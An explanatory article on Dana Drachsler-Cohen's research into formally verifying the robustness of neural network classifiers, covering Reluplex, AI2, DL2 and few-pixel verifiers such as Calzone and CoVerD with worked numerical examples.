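# Dana Drachsler-Cohen on verifying the robustness of neural networks

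## Who Dana Drachsler-Cohen is and what it means to verify a neural network

Dana Drachsler-Cohen, who also writes her name without the hyphen, is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She works on verifying neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property. The property she has studied most is robustness. A robust network gives the same answer when someone changes its input slightly.

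According to the Technion alumni profile *Dana Drachsler Cohen*, she took her bachelor's degree and, in 2017, her doctorate in computer science at the Technion, on a direct track. Before turning to neural networks, she worked as a student with Erez Petrank on data structures that several processor threads can use at the same time. Her doctoral research under Eran Yahav covered such structures and program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. She was then a postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zurich until 2019, hosted by Martin Vechev, who had written a paper on search trees with her and Yahav in 2014. After that, she joined the Technion's electrical and computer engineering faculty. Older pages give her title as assistant professor; by August 2026 she described herself as an associate professor and leader of the SAFE lab (Secure Artificial Intelligence via Formal Methods and Engineering).

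In a January 2019 talk abstract, Drachsler-Cohen (2019) said her goal was to develop new automatic techniques for making deep learning, programmable computer networks and blockchains safe and reliable. Her lab has a narrower aim, "to mathematically prove the safety of deep learning models", using practical systems that scale beyond existing methods. In *Enhancing the Safety of Neural Networks via Verification of Global Properties*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, she wrote that combining high accuracy with strong guarantees over all inputs "remains an open challenge". She has also worked with language models. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), presented at a 2026 conference, describes a method for picking the correct program out of several that a language model has written. A model compares the programs in pairs, and the method's success rate beat that of the previous best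 method by 13.0% on average.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A proof needs an exact statement, and for a neural network it is not obvious what that statement should be. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give the example of a network that recognises animals. To call it correct in the mathematical sense, someone would first have to define which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Robustness is a weaker requirement that can be expressed as a formula.

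These networks are mostly classifiers. A classifier gives each possible class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU, which turns a negative total into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged.

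Take an image of only two pixels, left (L) and right (R), with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A toy classifier sorts such images into "edge", meaning that the left pixel is clearly the brighter one, and "bright", meaning that the image is light overall. It has two ReLU neurons, one for the difference between the pixels and one for their sum:

- score for "edge" = max(0, L − R)
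- score for "bright" = 1.5 × max(0, L + R − 1)

| Image (L, R) | Score for "edge" | Score for "bright" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.00 | edge |
| (0.65, 0.45) | 0.20 | 0.15 | edge |
| (0.68, 0.48) | 0.20 | 0.24 | bright |

Suppose "edge" is the right answer for the original image, (0.60, 0.40), and brightening both pixels by 0.08 doesn't change the right answer. Then (0.68, 0.48) is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Real classifiers have the same weakness. *AI2*, the 2018 paper by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues that brought Drachsler-Cohen into this field, shows a handwritten 0 that a network classified as a 9 after an attack added calculated noise to the picture.

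Ruling out such cases requires first choosing a perturbation, a kind of change with a limit on its size. Here each pixel may move up or down by at most δ. The classifier is locally robust at (0.60, 0.40) if it gives the same answer for every image within those limits. More generally, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ whose coordinates each lie within δ of those of x. This definition concerns only one input and its surroundings. It requires only that the label stay the same, so a classifier can be robust at x even if it mislabels x.

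### Why testing cannot settle the question

One image with a different answer is enough to refute local robustness, and the third row of the table gives one for δ = 0.08. That image is at one corner of the square of permitted images. The classifier answers "edge" at the centre and the other three corners, so a tester who tried only those four images would miss it and wrongly conclude that the classifier is locally robust.

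Trying more points is an option with two pixels, but a real image has too many possible variations to try them all. Gehr and colleagues consider a picture of a handwritten 8 and an attacker who may take any pixel with an intensity above 0.915 and brighten it by any amount up to full white. Only 84 pixels qualify. But when intensities are stored as 64-bit numbers, each of those pixels can take roughly 55 trillion values, so the attacker has more than 10^1154 images to choose from. No one can run a network on all of them, and even if it classifies the first billion correctly, nearly all of them remain untested.

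Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty. Katz and colleagues worked with an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks replaced a large lookup table. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks because their inputs vary continuously, and a network can respond wrongly to an encounter that falls between any two of those tested.

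A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for the whole region at once. In the toy classifier, let δ be 0.05, so that L lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and R between 0.35 and 0.45. Then L − R is at least 0.10, so the score for "edge" is at least 0.10 everywhere. The sum L + R − 1 is at most 0.10, so the score for "bright" is at most 0.15. These four additions and subtractions cover infinitely many images, but they don't prove the property, because the bounds allow a score of 0.10 for "edge" and 0.15 for "bright".

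Yet the classifier is robust at δ = 0.05. The score for "edge" drops to 0.10 only at (0.55, 0.45), where the score for "bright" is 0. The score for "bright" rises to 0.15 only at (0.65, 0.45), where the score for "edge" is 0.20. No image has both an "edge" score of 0.10 and a "bright" score of 0.15, but the calculation didn't account for this because it treated each score separately.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. The calculation with lower and upper limits is sound because the limits enclose every possible score, but it is not complete. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, the region may contain an adversarial example or the verifier's estimates may be too loose, and the failure alone does not show which.

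A program that answered "not proved" to everything would be sound but useless. A verifier's usefulness depends on how many true properties it can prove, how large a network it can handle, and how long it takes. Methods differ mostly in how they trade these off.

### Exact verification before 2018

Splitting the toy case in two settles it exactly. If L + R is at most 1, the sum neuron outputs 0, and "edge" scores at least 0.10 while "bright" scores 0. If L + R is greater than 1, the sum neuron is active, and the lead of "edge" over "bright" is a linear expression, 1.5 − 0.5L − 2.5R. Within the permitted limits, this lead is smallest at (0.65, 0.45), where it equals 0.05. "Edge" wins in both cases, which completes the proof. The same expression gives the smallest δ at which the answer stops being safe, about 0.067.

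The difference neuron needed no split, since L − R stays positive throughout the region. In a larger network, many neurons can be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. With n such neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive (about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300), and each is a separate linear problem.

Could a cleverer method avoid the explosion? Katz and colleagues proved that the underlying question, whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking is indeed quick here: given a suspect input, run the network on it. For the hardness they built a network that imitates a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one must choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause, made of three conditions,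 has at least one that holds. If each condition is a number q, 1 for true and 0 for false, then the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one condition holds and 0 when none does, and a single ReLU neuron suffices to compute it. Add up the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice solves the puzzle. (A further set of neurons keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Anyone with a fast exact verifier would thus have a fast way of solving 3-SAT. The proof does not show that exact verification must take exponential time. Known exact methods can take that long, however, and Katz and colleagues observed the blow-up in practice when a solver simply enumerated the cases.

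Their own verifier, Reluplex, delays the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, building on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, for its value before and after the function, and at first allows the two values to be inconsistent with the function. It then fixes these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after fixing it five times. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it searches, which often shows that only one of the two cases is possible. Katz and colleagues report that after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, Reluplex frequently did not need to split the rest.

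Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within a four-hour limit, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, solved three, and the logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none. The problems came from the drone system, which consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only much smaller networks, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex also found a real fault, an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

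The robustness tests show how sharply verification time can rise as the region around an input grows. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one of the networks, each at five values of δ. For one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds. For another, it proved robustness at every value tried, but the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at δ = 0.1. The region was ten times wider, and the proof took over two thousand times as long. Tests of some other properties of the drone networks reached the time limit with no result, so a method that works "given enough time" may not finish in practice. Global robustness, the corresponding requirement for all inputs at once, could be proved only on small networks.

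Reluplex is sound and complete as a set of mathematical rules, but the program that carried them out used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but they acknowledged that these precautions did not guarantee soundness.

All the networks they tested took just five numbers as input and were fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Even a small black-and-white picture of a digit, 28 pixels by 28, is 784 numbers, one per pixel. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and according to Gehr and colleagues, no sound verifier could handle them at the time. They and Drachsler-Cohen gave up completeness to verify such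 networks.

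## 2018 to 2019: AI2 and DL2 at ETH Zurich

Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Martin Vechev built AI2, short for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence, at ETH Zurich. Its central technique, abstract interpretation, comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs, where Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the 1970s. Abstract interpretation analyses a program on a whole set of inputs at once by enclosing the set in a simple shape and calculating what the program does to that shape.

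### How AI2 builds a proof

AI2 takes an image and a perturbation, builds one shape that contains every image the perturbation allows, and passes that shape through the network layer by layer. For each kind of layer, Gehr and colleagues defined a transformer, an operation that turns one shape into another. A transformer is sound if the new shape contains everything the layer could produce from points in the old one. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so the last shape contains every set of scores that the network can give to a permitted image.

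The shapes usually contain extra points that no permitted image produces. Like the loose limits in the toy example, these points can make a proof fail but can't make a false property look proved.

A zonotope is a centre-symmetric convex shape that records how variables depend on each other. Multiplying it by weights and adding constants is easy and produces another zonotope, with no loss of precision. Convolutional layers need the same arithmetic, since sliding a filter across a picture is equivalent to multiplying by one large matrix in which the filter's weights repeat.

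ReLU is harder because it treats positive and negative totals differently. For each neuron in turn, AI2 cuts the shape where the neuron's total is zero. It leaves the positive part alone, sets the neuron's value to 0 throughout the negative part, and encloses both results in a single new shape. (It handles max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, in a similar way.) Rejoining the parts keeps the number of cases from doubling with every neuron, as it can in exact verification, but adds extra points to the shape.

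AI2 checks whether the final shape overlaps the region where some other class scores higher. If it doesn't, the network is robust for every permitted image.

### An example with two kinds of shape

Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer that computes y1 = 2·x1 − x2 and y2 = x2 and then applies ReLU to both. The example has four possible inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | Before ReLU (y1, y2) | After ReLU (y1, y2) |
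|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Suppose we want to prove that y1 is at least −2 before the ReLU. The table shows that this is true, but a verifier that works with shapes doesn't check the inputs one by one.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable its own lower and upper limit. Here x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 3, so y1 could be anything from 2·0 − 3 = −3 to 2·2 − 1 = 3. The proof fails because of the corner (0, 3), which is in the box but is not an input. The failed calculation for the toy classifier in the previous section also used boxes.

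A zonotope describes the inputs with shared terms. Let a, b and c each range from −1 to 1, and write

- x1 = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b
- x2 = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c

All four inputs have this form. The corner (0, 3) does not, because x1 is 0 only when a and b are both −1, and then x2 is at most 2. Substituting gives y1 = 0.5a + b − 0.5c, which ranges from −2 to 2, so the zonotope proves the property. Part of the a term cancels in the subtraction. This can't happen with a box, because a box doesn't record that x1 and x2 both depend on a.

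The next step applies the ReLU to y1. AI2 encloses the part where y1 is positive or zero by restricting b to between 0 and 1. In the other part, y1 becomes 0, which leaves a line segment. This segment already lies inside the first shape, so joining the two gives the first shape again. But that shape still extends to y1 = −1, for example at a = −1, b = 0, c = 1, so AI2 can't use it to prove that y1 is at least 0, even though a ReLU output is never negative. Cutting a zonotope with a straight line usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, and the closest zonotope enclosing that shape extends beyond the cut. The cruder box puts y1 between 0 and 3 after the ReLU, which is enough to prove that y1 is at least 0.

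The network chooses the class with the larger output. In the final zonotope, y2 − y1 = 2 − b + c, which is never below 0, so the second class always scores at least as high as the first. The box cannot be used to prove which class scores higher, because it includes the point y1 = 3, y2 = 1.

### What AI2 proved in experiments

Gehr and colleagues used two collections of 60,000 images each, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They chose ten images from each and applied the brightening perturbation described earlier, in which an attacker may brighten any pixel with an intensity of at least 1 − δ. Six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per collection. The perturbation is narrow, since the attacker can't darken pixels or change any that aren't already close to white.

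The convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons. AI2 finished within a minute and a half on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved none of the properties with boxes when δ was 0.025 or more, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045.

The comparison with Reluplex, the exact verifier, used fully connected networks because Reluplex could not handle convolutional ones. On the largest MNIST network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. It proved 45 when it kept up to 64 zonotopes instead of rejoining everything into one. Reluplex proved none within the one-hour limit per property, but it disproved some by returning counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do. Those properties must be among the 15 that AI2 left unproved, so not all of the 15 are failures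 of precision.

On networks of up to 600 neurons, AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties, and Reluplex typically took a few minutes. On a network of six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties, while Reluplex proved 3. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes but were impractical because they took several days even on the smallest networks.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences, which are ways of training a network to resist attacks. They retrained an MNIST network with three defences, GSS, Ensemble and MMSTV. All three target the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that calculates one direction likely to cause a misclassification and moves the image along it. For each of 20 images, they searched for the longest step δ in that direction for which AI2 could prove the network robust along the whole line. The average δ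 was 0.026 for the original network, 0.031 for GSS, 0.042 for Ensemble and 0.209 for MMSTV, which had the longest verified step on all 20 images.

Each of these proofs covers a single line through a 784-dimensional space, so the figures give no guarantee against an attack that changes direction after a small step and leaves that line. The figures also measure only what AI2 could prove, so a network with a low figure may be more robust than it appears. The experiment showed that MMSTV made resistance to this one attack much easier to prove.

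### Verifiers after AI2

Gehr, Vechev and other researchers at ETH soon replaced AI2's general-purpose shapes with ones designed for neural networks. Drachsler-Cohen did not co-author this work. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which verified 97% of the cases tested on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, in 133 seconds on average. In these tests, every pixel could change by up to 0.1, a much broader perturbation than brightening.

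Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). They argued that AI2's shapes were either too slow for large networks, like polyhedra, or too imprecise, like zonotopes. DeepPoly gives each neuron numerical limits and one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. For example, if a neuron's total x lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU output is at most 0.5x + 1, the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower bound is either 0 or x, whichever encloses less extra area. The method needs no splitting or rejoining.

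Methods of this kind, known as bound propagation, now lead the field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers and found that the best were converging on bound propagation run on graphics processors. These verifiers add branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases when the first bounds are too loose. This recovers some of the exactness lost in AI2's approximations. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding 1,082 counterexamples. PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and fourth, still used zonotopes.

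The competition's largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), but it was in a secondary track, and some of its tasks changed only one pixel. The main track's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and each task had a 100-second limit. The main track also included some networks with over 60 million parameters, but these took only two or five numbers as input. The drone networks from the Reluplex paper were also in the competition, now with a limit of about two minutes per property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition took place again in Lisbon in 2026.

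### Proofs about real numbers on computers that round

AI2's soundness theorem treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In 64-bit arithmetic with rounding down, a computer working from left to right loses the 1 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The same network can therefore produce different scores on machines that add numbers in different orders.

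In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack verifiers. They searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because their exact analysis leaves no margin for rounding error.

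The problem also arose in the 2025 competition. Some counterexamples that a verifier found on one machine did not violate the property on another. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they accepted more counterexamples, so several supposed proofs counted as errors. NNV's incorrect results rose from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20, while the winner had none with or without the tolerance.

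One reply is to include rounding in the analysis, as DeepZ and DeepPoly do, but the verifier may still have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) prepared a network that triggered a fault in an existing certifier, a program that checks whether individual answers are robust. It certified over 98% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

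They then wrote their own certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier first calculates an upper limit, K, on how fast one class's lead over another can shrink as the input changes. An answer is robust to changes of size ε if its lead over every other class is greater than K × ε. The certifier avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but the proof does not cover the rounding done by the network it certifies.

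This remaining gap, caused by rounding, is a small concern for a network that its user has trained, but a real one for a network downloaded from a stranger. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verified certifier on three networks trained in the ordinary way. False certificates existed only for changes of around a millionth or less, and a search of the certified test images found none at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But in floating-point arithmetic, adding such a large number to a small one loses some of the small number's precision, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images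 had adversarial examples within the certified distance. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the number was 370. Murray's new certifier adds a limit on the rounding error across the whole region, and it rejected every certificate that the search had refuted.

### DL2: from a logical rule to a loss

AI2 checks a network that already exists. With DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), Drachsler-Cohen and five colleagues worked on getting a network to have a desired property in the first place. Networks learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong their answers are. The training program calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. A logical rule is either true or false and gives no such direction. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate rules into losses that do:

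- "s is at most t" becomes max(s − t, 0), the amount by which s is too large.
- "A and B" becomes the loss for A plus the loss for B.
- "A or B" becomes the loss for A times the loss for B.

A sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, since losses are never negative, and a product is zero if either is. For the strict comparison "less than", DL2 adds a penalty when the two sides are equal, and it rewrites "not" using the other rules. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds.

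One of their constraints concerns a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, including baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The total probability p of these five should be either very small or very large, because a picture either shows a person or doesn't. If "very small" means below 0.05 and "very large" means above 0.95, then p = 0.3 misses the first limit by 0.25 and the second by 0.65, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625. If p = 0.02, the first condition holds and the loss is 0. Between the two limits, reducing the loss pushes p down if it is below 0.5 and up if it is above.

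The way a constraint is translated into a loss affects whether optimisation can satisfy it. For the constraint that two numbers both equal 1, DL2 gives a loss of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 at the point (0.2, 0.2), and its gradient leads towards the solution. According to Fischer and colleagues, an earlier translation called Probabilistic Soft Logic has a gradient of zero at that point, so the optimisation stops there without satisfying the constraint.

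Training can also use constraints on images outside the training set, such as "every image within a distance ε of this one gets a high probability for the right label". DL2 then alternates between searching the surroundings of a training image for the worst violation and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that point. Fischer and colleagues call such constraints global, although they concern the surroundings of known images and not all possible inputs.

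For this robustness constraint on CIFAR-10, the share of cases that satisfied it rose from 0% to 99.95%, while accuracy stayed at 92.18%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because an image counts among its own surroundings and a misclassified image should therefore fail the constraint. Either the search missed violations or the figures come from different sets of images. Results for other constraints varied. For one that limits how fast the scores may change, the share rose from 0% to 98.64% on a collection of clothing images, but accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%. The robustness constraint also slowed training, from 14 to 866 seconds for one pass through MNIST.

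Rules can also partly replace labelled examples. When only a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images had labels, the constraint on groups such as people raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%. In another test, a network trained using only logical rules learned to estimate shortest distances in a graph. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the correct answers.

Training with DL2 makes a network more likely to satisfy a property but doesn't prove that it does. The theorem that zero loss means a satisfied constraint applies only to the inputs at which the program evaluates the loss. Training reduces the average loss over examples, and the gradient-based search for violations can miss some. Anyone who needs a guarantee still has to run a verifier on the trained network.

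DL2 can also search for an input that meets given conditions on a trained network. For example, a user might ask for an image that the network classifies as a truck but that differs from a photograph of a deer by less than 25 brightness levels per pixel. DL2 turns the conditions into a loss and adjusts the image until the loss reaches zero or time runs out. If the search succeeds, anyone can verify the result by running the network on the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, and Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their unsolved queries have solutions.

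They tested 18 types of query on five image collections, with a limit of two minutes per query, and DL2 usually found a solution within 40 seconds. On large networks such as ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, it solved all ten queries that asked for any image of a given class, but only one of ten that also required the image to stay close to a given photograph.

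## 2023 to 2026: proofs and attacks when only a few pixels change

The perturbations in the AI2 and DeepPoly experiments are limited in how much each pixel's value may change. At the Technion, Drachsler-Cohen and her students studied few-pixel attacks, in which the attacker may change at most t pixels but can give each of them any value. The images the attacker can produce form a set called an L0-ball.

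Changing a single pixel (t = 1) can be enough to make a network misclassify an image. The attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did this for 67.97% of the test images from CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of those from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### Why ordinary verifiers fail

An attacker who can change one pixel of the toy classifier's two-pixel image (0.60, 0.40) can turn the left pixel white, giving (1.00, 0.40), or the right pixel white, giving (0.60, 1.00). The reachable images form a cross, with one horizontal and one vertical line through the original. The attacker can't reach the point halfway between the two whitened images, (0.80, 0.70), because it differs from the original in both pixels.

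A convex shape contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The cross is therefore not convex, and any convex shape that encloses it also contains unreachable images such as (0.80, 0.70). A box adds especially many of these. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box around the cross is the whole square. For a real photograph, the smallest box contains every possible image. No useful classifier is robust over that whole box, because it would have to give every image the same answer.

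A verifier can avoid this by fixing which t pixels may change. The reachable images then form a box, in which those pixels range from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. But the verifier has to repeat the proof for every set of t pixels, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Sets of pixels to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 |
| 4 | about 15.6 billion |
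| 5 | about 2.4 trillion |

At a thousand proofs per second, checking every set of four pixels in one image would take about six months, and every set of five would take 77 years.

### Calzone: one proof for many sets

In 2023, Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, to their knowledge the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. It uses the fact that if no change to 50 particular pixels alters an image's classification, no change to any four of them does either. A set of 50 pixels contains 230,300 sets of four, so one successful proof covers them all.

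The larger sets must overlap enough that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For an image with seven pixels and t = 2, these seven sets are enough:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each of the 21 possible pairs appears in exactly one set, so seven proofs can replace 21. (This arrangement is known as the Fano plane.)

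If the verifier fails to prove robustness for {1,2,3}, an attack may still be impossible, since the box for this set includes images in which all three pixels have changed. Calzone therefore splits the set into smaller ones that cover the same groups of t pixels, here {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. If the verifier proves robustness for all three, the total is ten attempts, still fewer than 21.

For a real image, the splitting can take several rounds. Once a set has only t pixels, splitting it further is pointless, and an exact method has to decide the case. Calzone is complete because it uses a mixed-integer program (MIP) for this step, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent which ReLU neurons are active.

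Set size has a large effect on the running time. Large sets require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail and lead to more work. Calzone tries random sets of different sizes to estimate how often the proofs succeed. It then chooses the sizes using dynamic programming, which builds the best plan from the best plans for smaller problems.

In tests with up to five pixels, it usually finished within a few minutes, though the hardest cases took a few hours. A baseline using only mixed-integer programming failed to scale at three pixels.

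### CoVerD: coverings from geometry

Calzone still had to prove robustness for a very large number of pixel sets. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, reduced the work with better coverings. Some of the coverings with the fewest sets come from finite geometry, which studies systems with finitely many points and lines. In a projective plane, such as the Fano plane, any two points lie on exactly one line. If pixels are points, the lines therefore cover every pair of pixels exactly once. To cover every set of three or more pixels, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts replace the lines.

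These geometries exist only for certain numbers of points, and an image rarely has the right number. CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and colleagues built, takes a geometry with too many points, picks as many points at random as the image has pixels, and deletes the rest. If an image has five pixels, for instance, deleting points 6 and 7 from the Fano plane leaves

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5}

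and the set {1}, which is no longer needed. The sets still cover all ten pairs but now differ in size. A standard covering design requires equal sizes. Shapira and colleagues dropped this requirement and called the result a covering verification design.

This can save a lot in larger cases. For example, one projective plane has 871 points and 871 lines, with 30 points on each line. Deleting 87 points leaves 784, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The lines then give at most 871 sets, which together cover all 306,936 pairs of pixels.

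Since sets that are too large tend to fail and sets that are too small waste proofs, CoVerD needs to know the sizes before it commits to a covering. Building every candidate would take too much time and memory. Shapira and colleagues instead proved formulas for the mean and variance of the sizes. If the geometry has w points and k points in each set, and the image has v pixels, then

- mean m = v × k / w
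- variance = m × (1 + (v − 1)(k − 1)/(w − 1) − m)

For the plane with 871 points, the sets have a mean size of 27 pixels and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so most are close to the average. CoVerD compares the candidate coverings by their predicted sizes and generates only the one it chooses. It generates this covering during verification, so it needs little memory and can divide the work among several processors.

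On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It could also handle larger L0-balls.

### The tightest convex shape around an L0-ball

For each set of pixels, CoVerD runs GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and uses DeepPoly's linear bounds. CoVerD sometimes runs it a million times for one image. When the set has 100 pixels, the box lets all 100 change at once, although the attacker may change only t of them. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) found a way to apply the limit t inside the box as well.

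Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen started from the convex hull of the L0-ball, which is the smallest convex shape that contains it. Each pixel's change can be expressed as a fraction of the most it could change in that direction. They proved that the hull consists of exactly those images in the box for which these fractions add up to at most t. In the example with the cross, (0.80, 0.70) moves the left pixel 0.20 of a possible 0.40 and the right pixel 0.30 of a possible 0.60. Each fraction is one half, so they add up to 1 and the image lies on the edge of the hull for t = 1.

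Without the box, the condition on the fractions describes a larger shape. This shape resembles an L1-ball, a diamond-shaped region that limits the total change over all pixels, but it is stretched by different amounts in different directions. When t is 2 or more, its corners extend beyond the box, because the whole allowance can go to one pixel, which can then change by t times its limit.

In an example from their paper, a neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃. Each input may range from −1 to 1, the original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the attacker may change two inputs. The neuron's original value is −0.6 − 0 + 4.55 = 3.95. To find a lower bound, the verifier calculates how much changing each input could reduce this value.

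| Input | Worst move | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | from −0.3 to −1 | −1.4 |
| y₂ | from 0 to 1 | −3 |
| y₃ | from 0.65 to −1 | −11.55 |

The three shapes give different bounds:

- The box allows all three moves, so the bound is 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12.
- The hull allows the two most damaging moves, so the bound is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6.
- The L1-like shape allows the worst move at double length, so the bound is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. This would put y₃ at −2.65, far outside its range.

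The aim is to prove that the output of the small network containing this neuron is never negative. The hull proves this because it gives a lower bound of 0.05, while the box gives only −1.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call the calculation over the hull top-t, because it adds up the t most damaging contributions. Two groups had proposed the idea in 2020 for greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The new version also covers colour images and other ranges. It could also apply to text, where an attacker replaces up to t words. Top-t loses no precision at this step, even though the L0-ball is not convex, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull.

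The L1-like shape does poorly even though its volume is very close to the hull's. With t = 2 and 20 pixels, it is only about 0.002% larger, and the difference shrinks as pixels are added. It does poorly because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the extra volume is in long, thin corners. In tests with t above 4, even the box, which has a far greater volume, led to more successful proofs than the L1-like shape.

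Top-t is still too weak to verify most image classifiers without a covering. Its bounds on linear functions are exact, but the verifier has to approximate the ReLU neurons, and the errors build up over the layers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on whole images with t = 1, using the first 100 test images for each network. On one fully connected MNIST network, it proved 94 of the 97 cases that Calzone had shown to be robust. On three convolutional MNIST networks, it proved 36 of 95, 57 of 93 and 43 of 94, and on a larger one it proved none of 94. It also proved none on the CIFAR-10 network or the two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, although Calzone had found between 61 and 83 robust cases on each.

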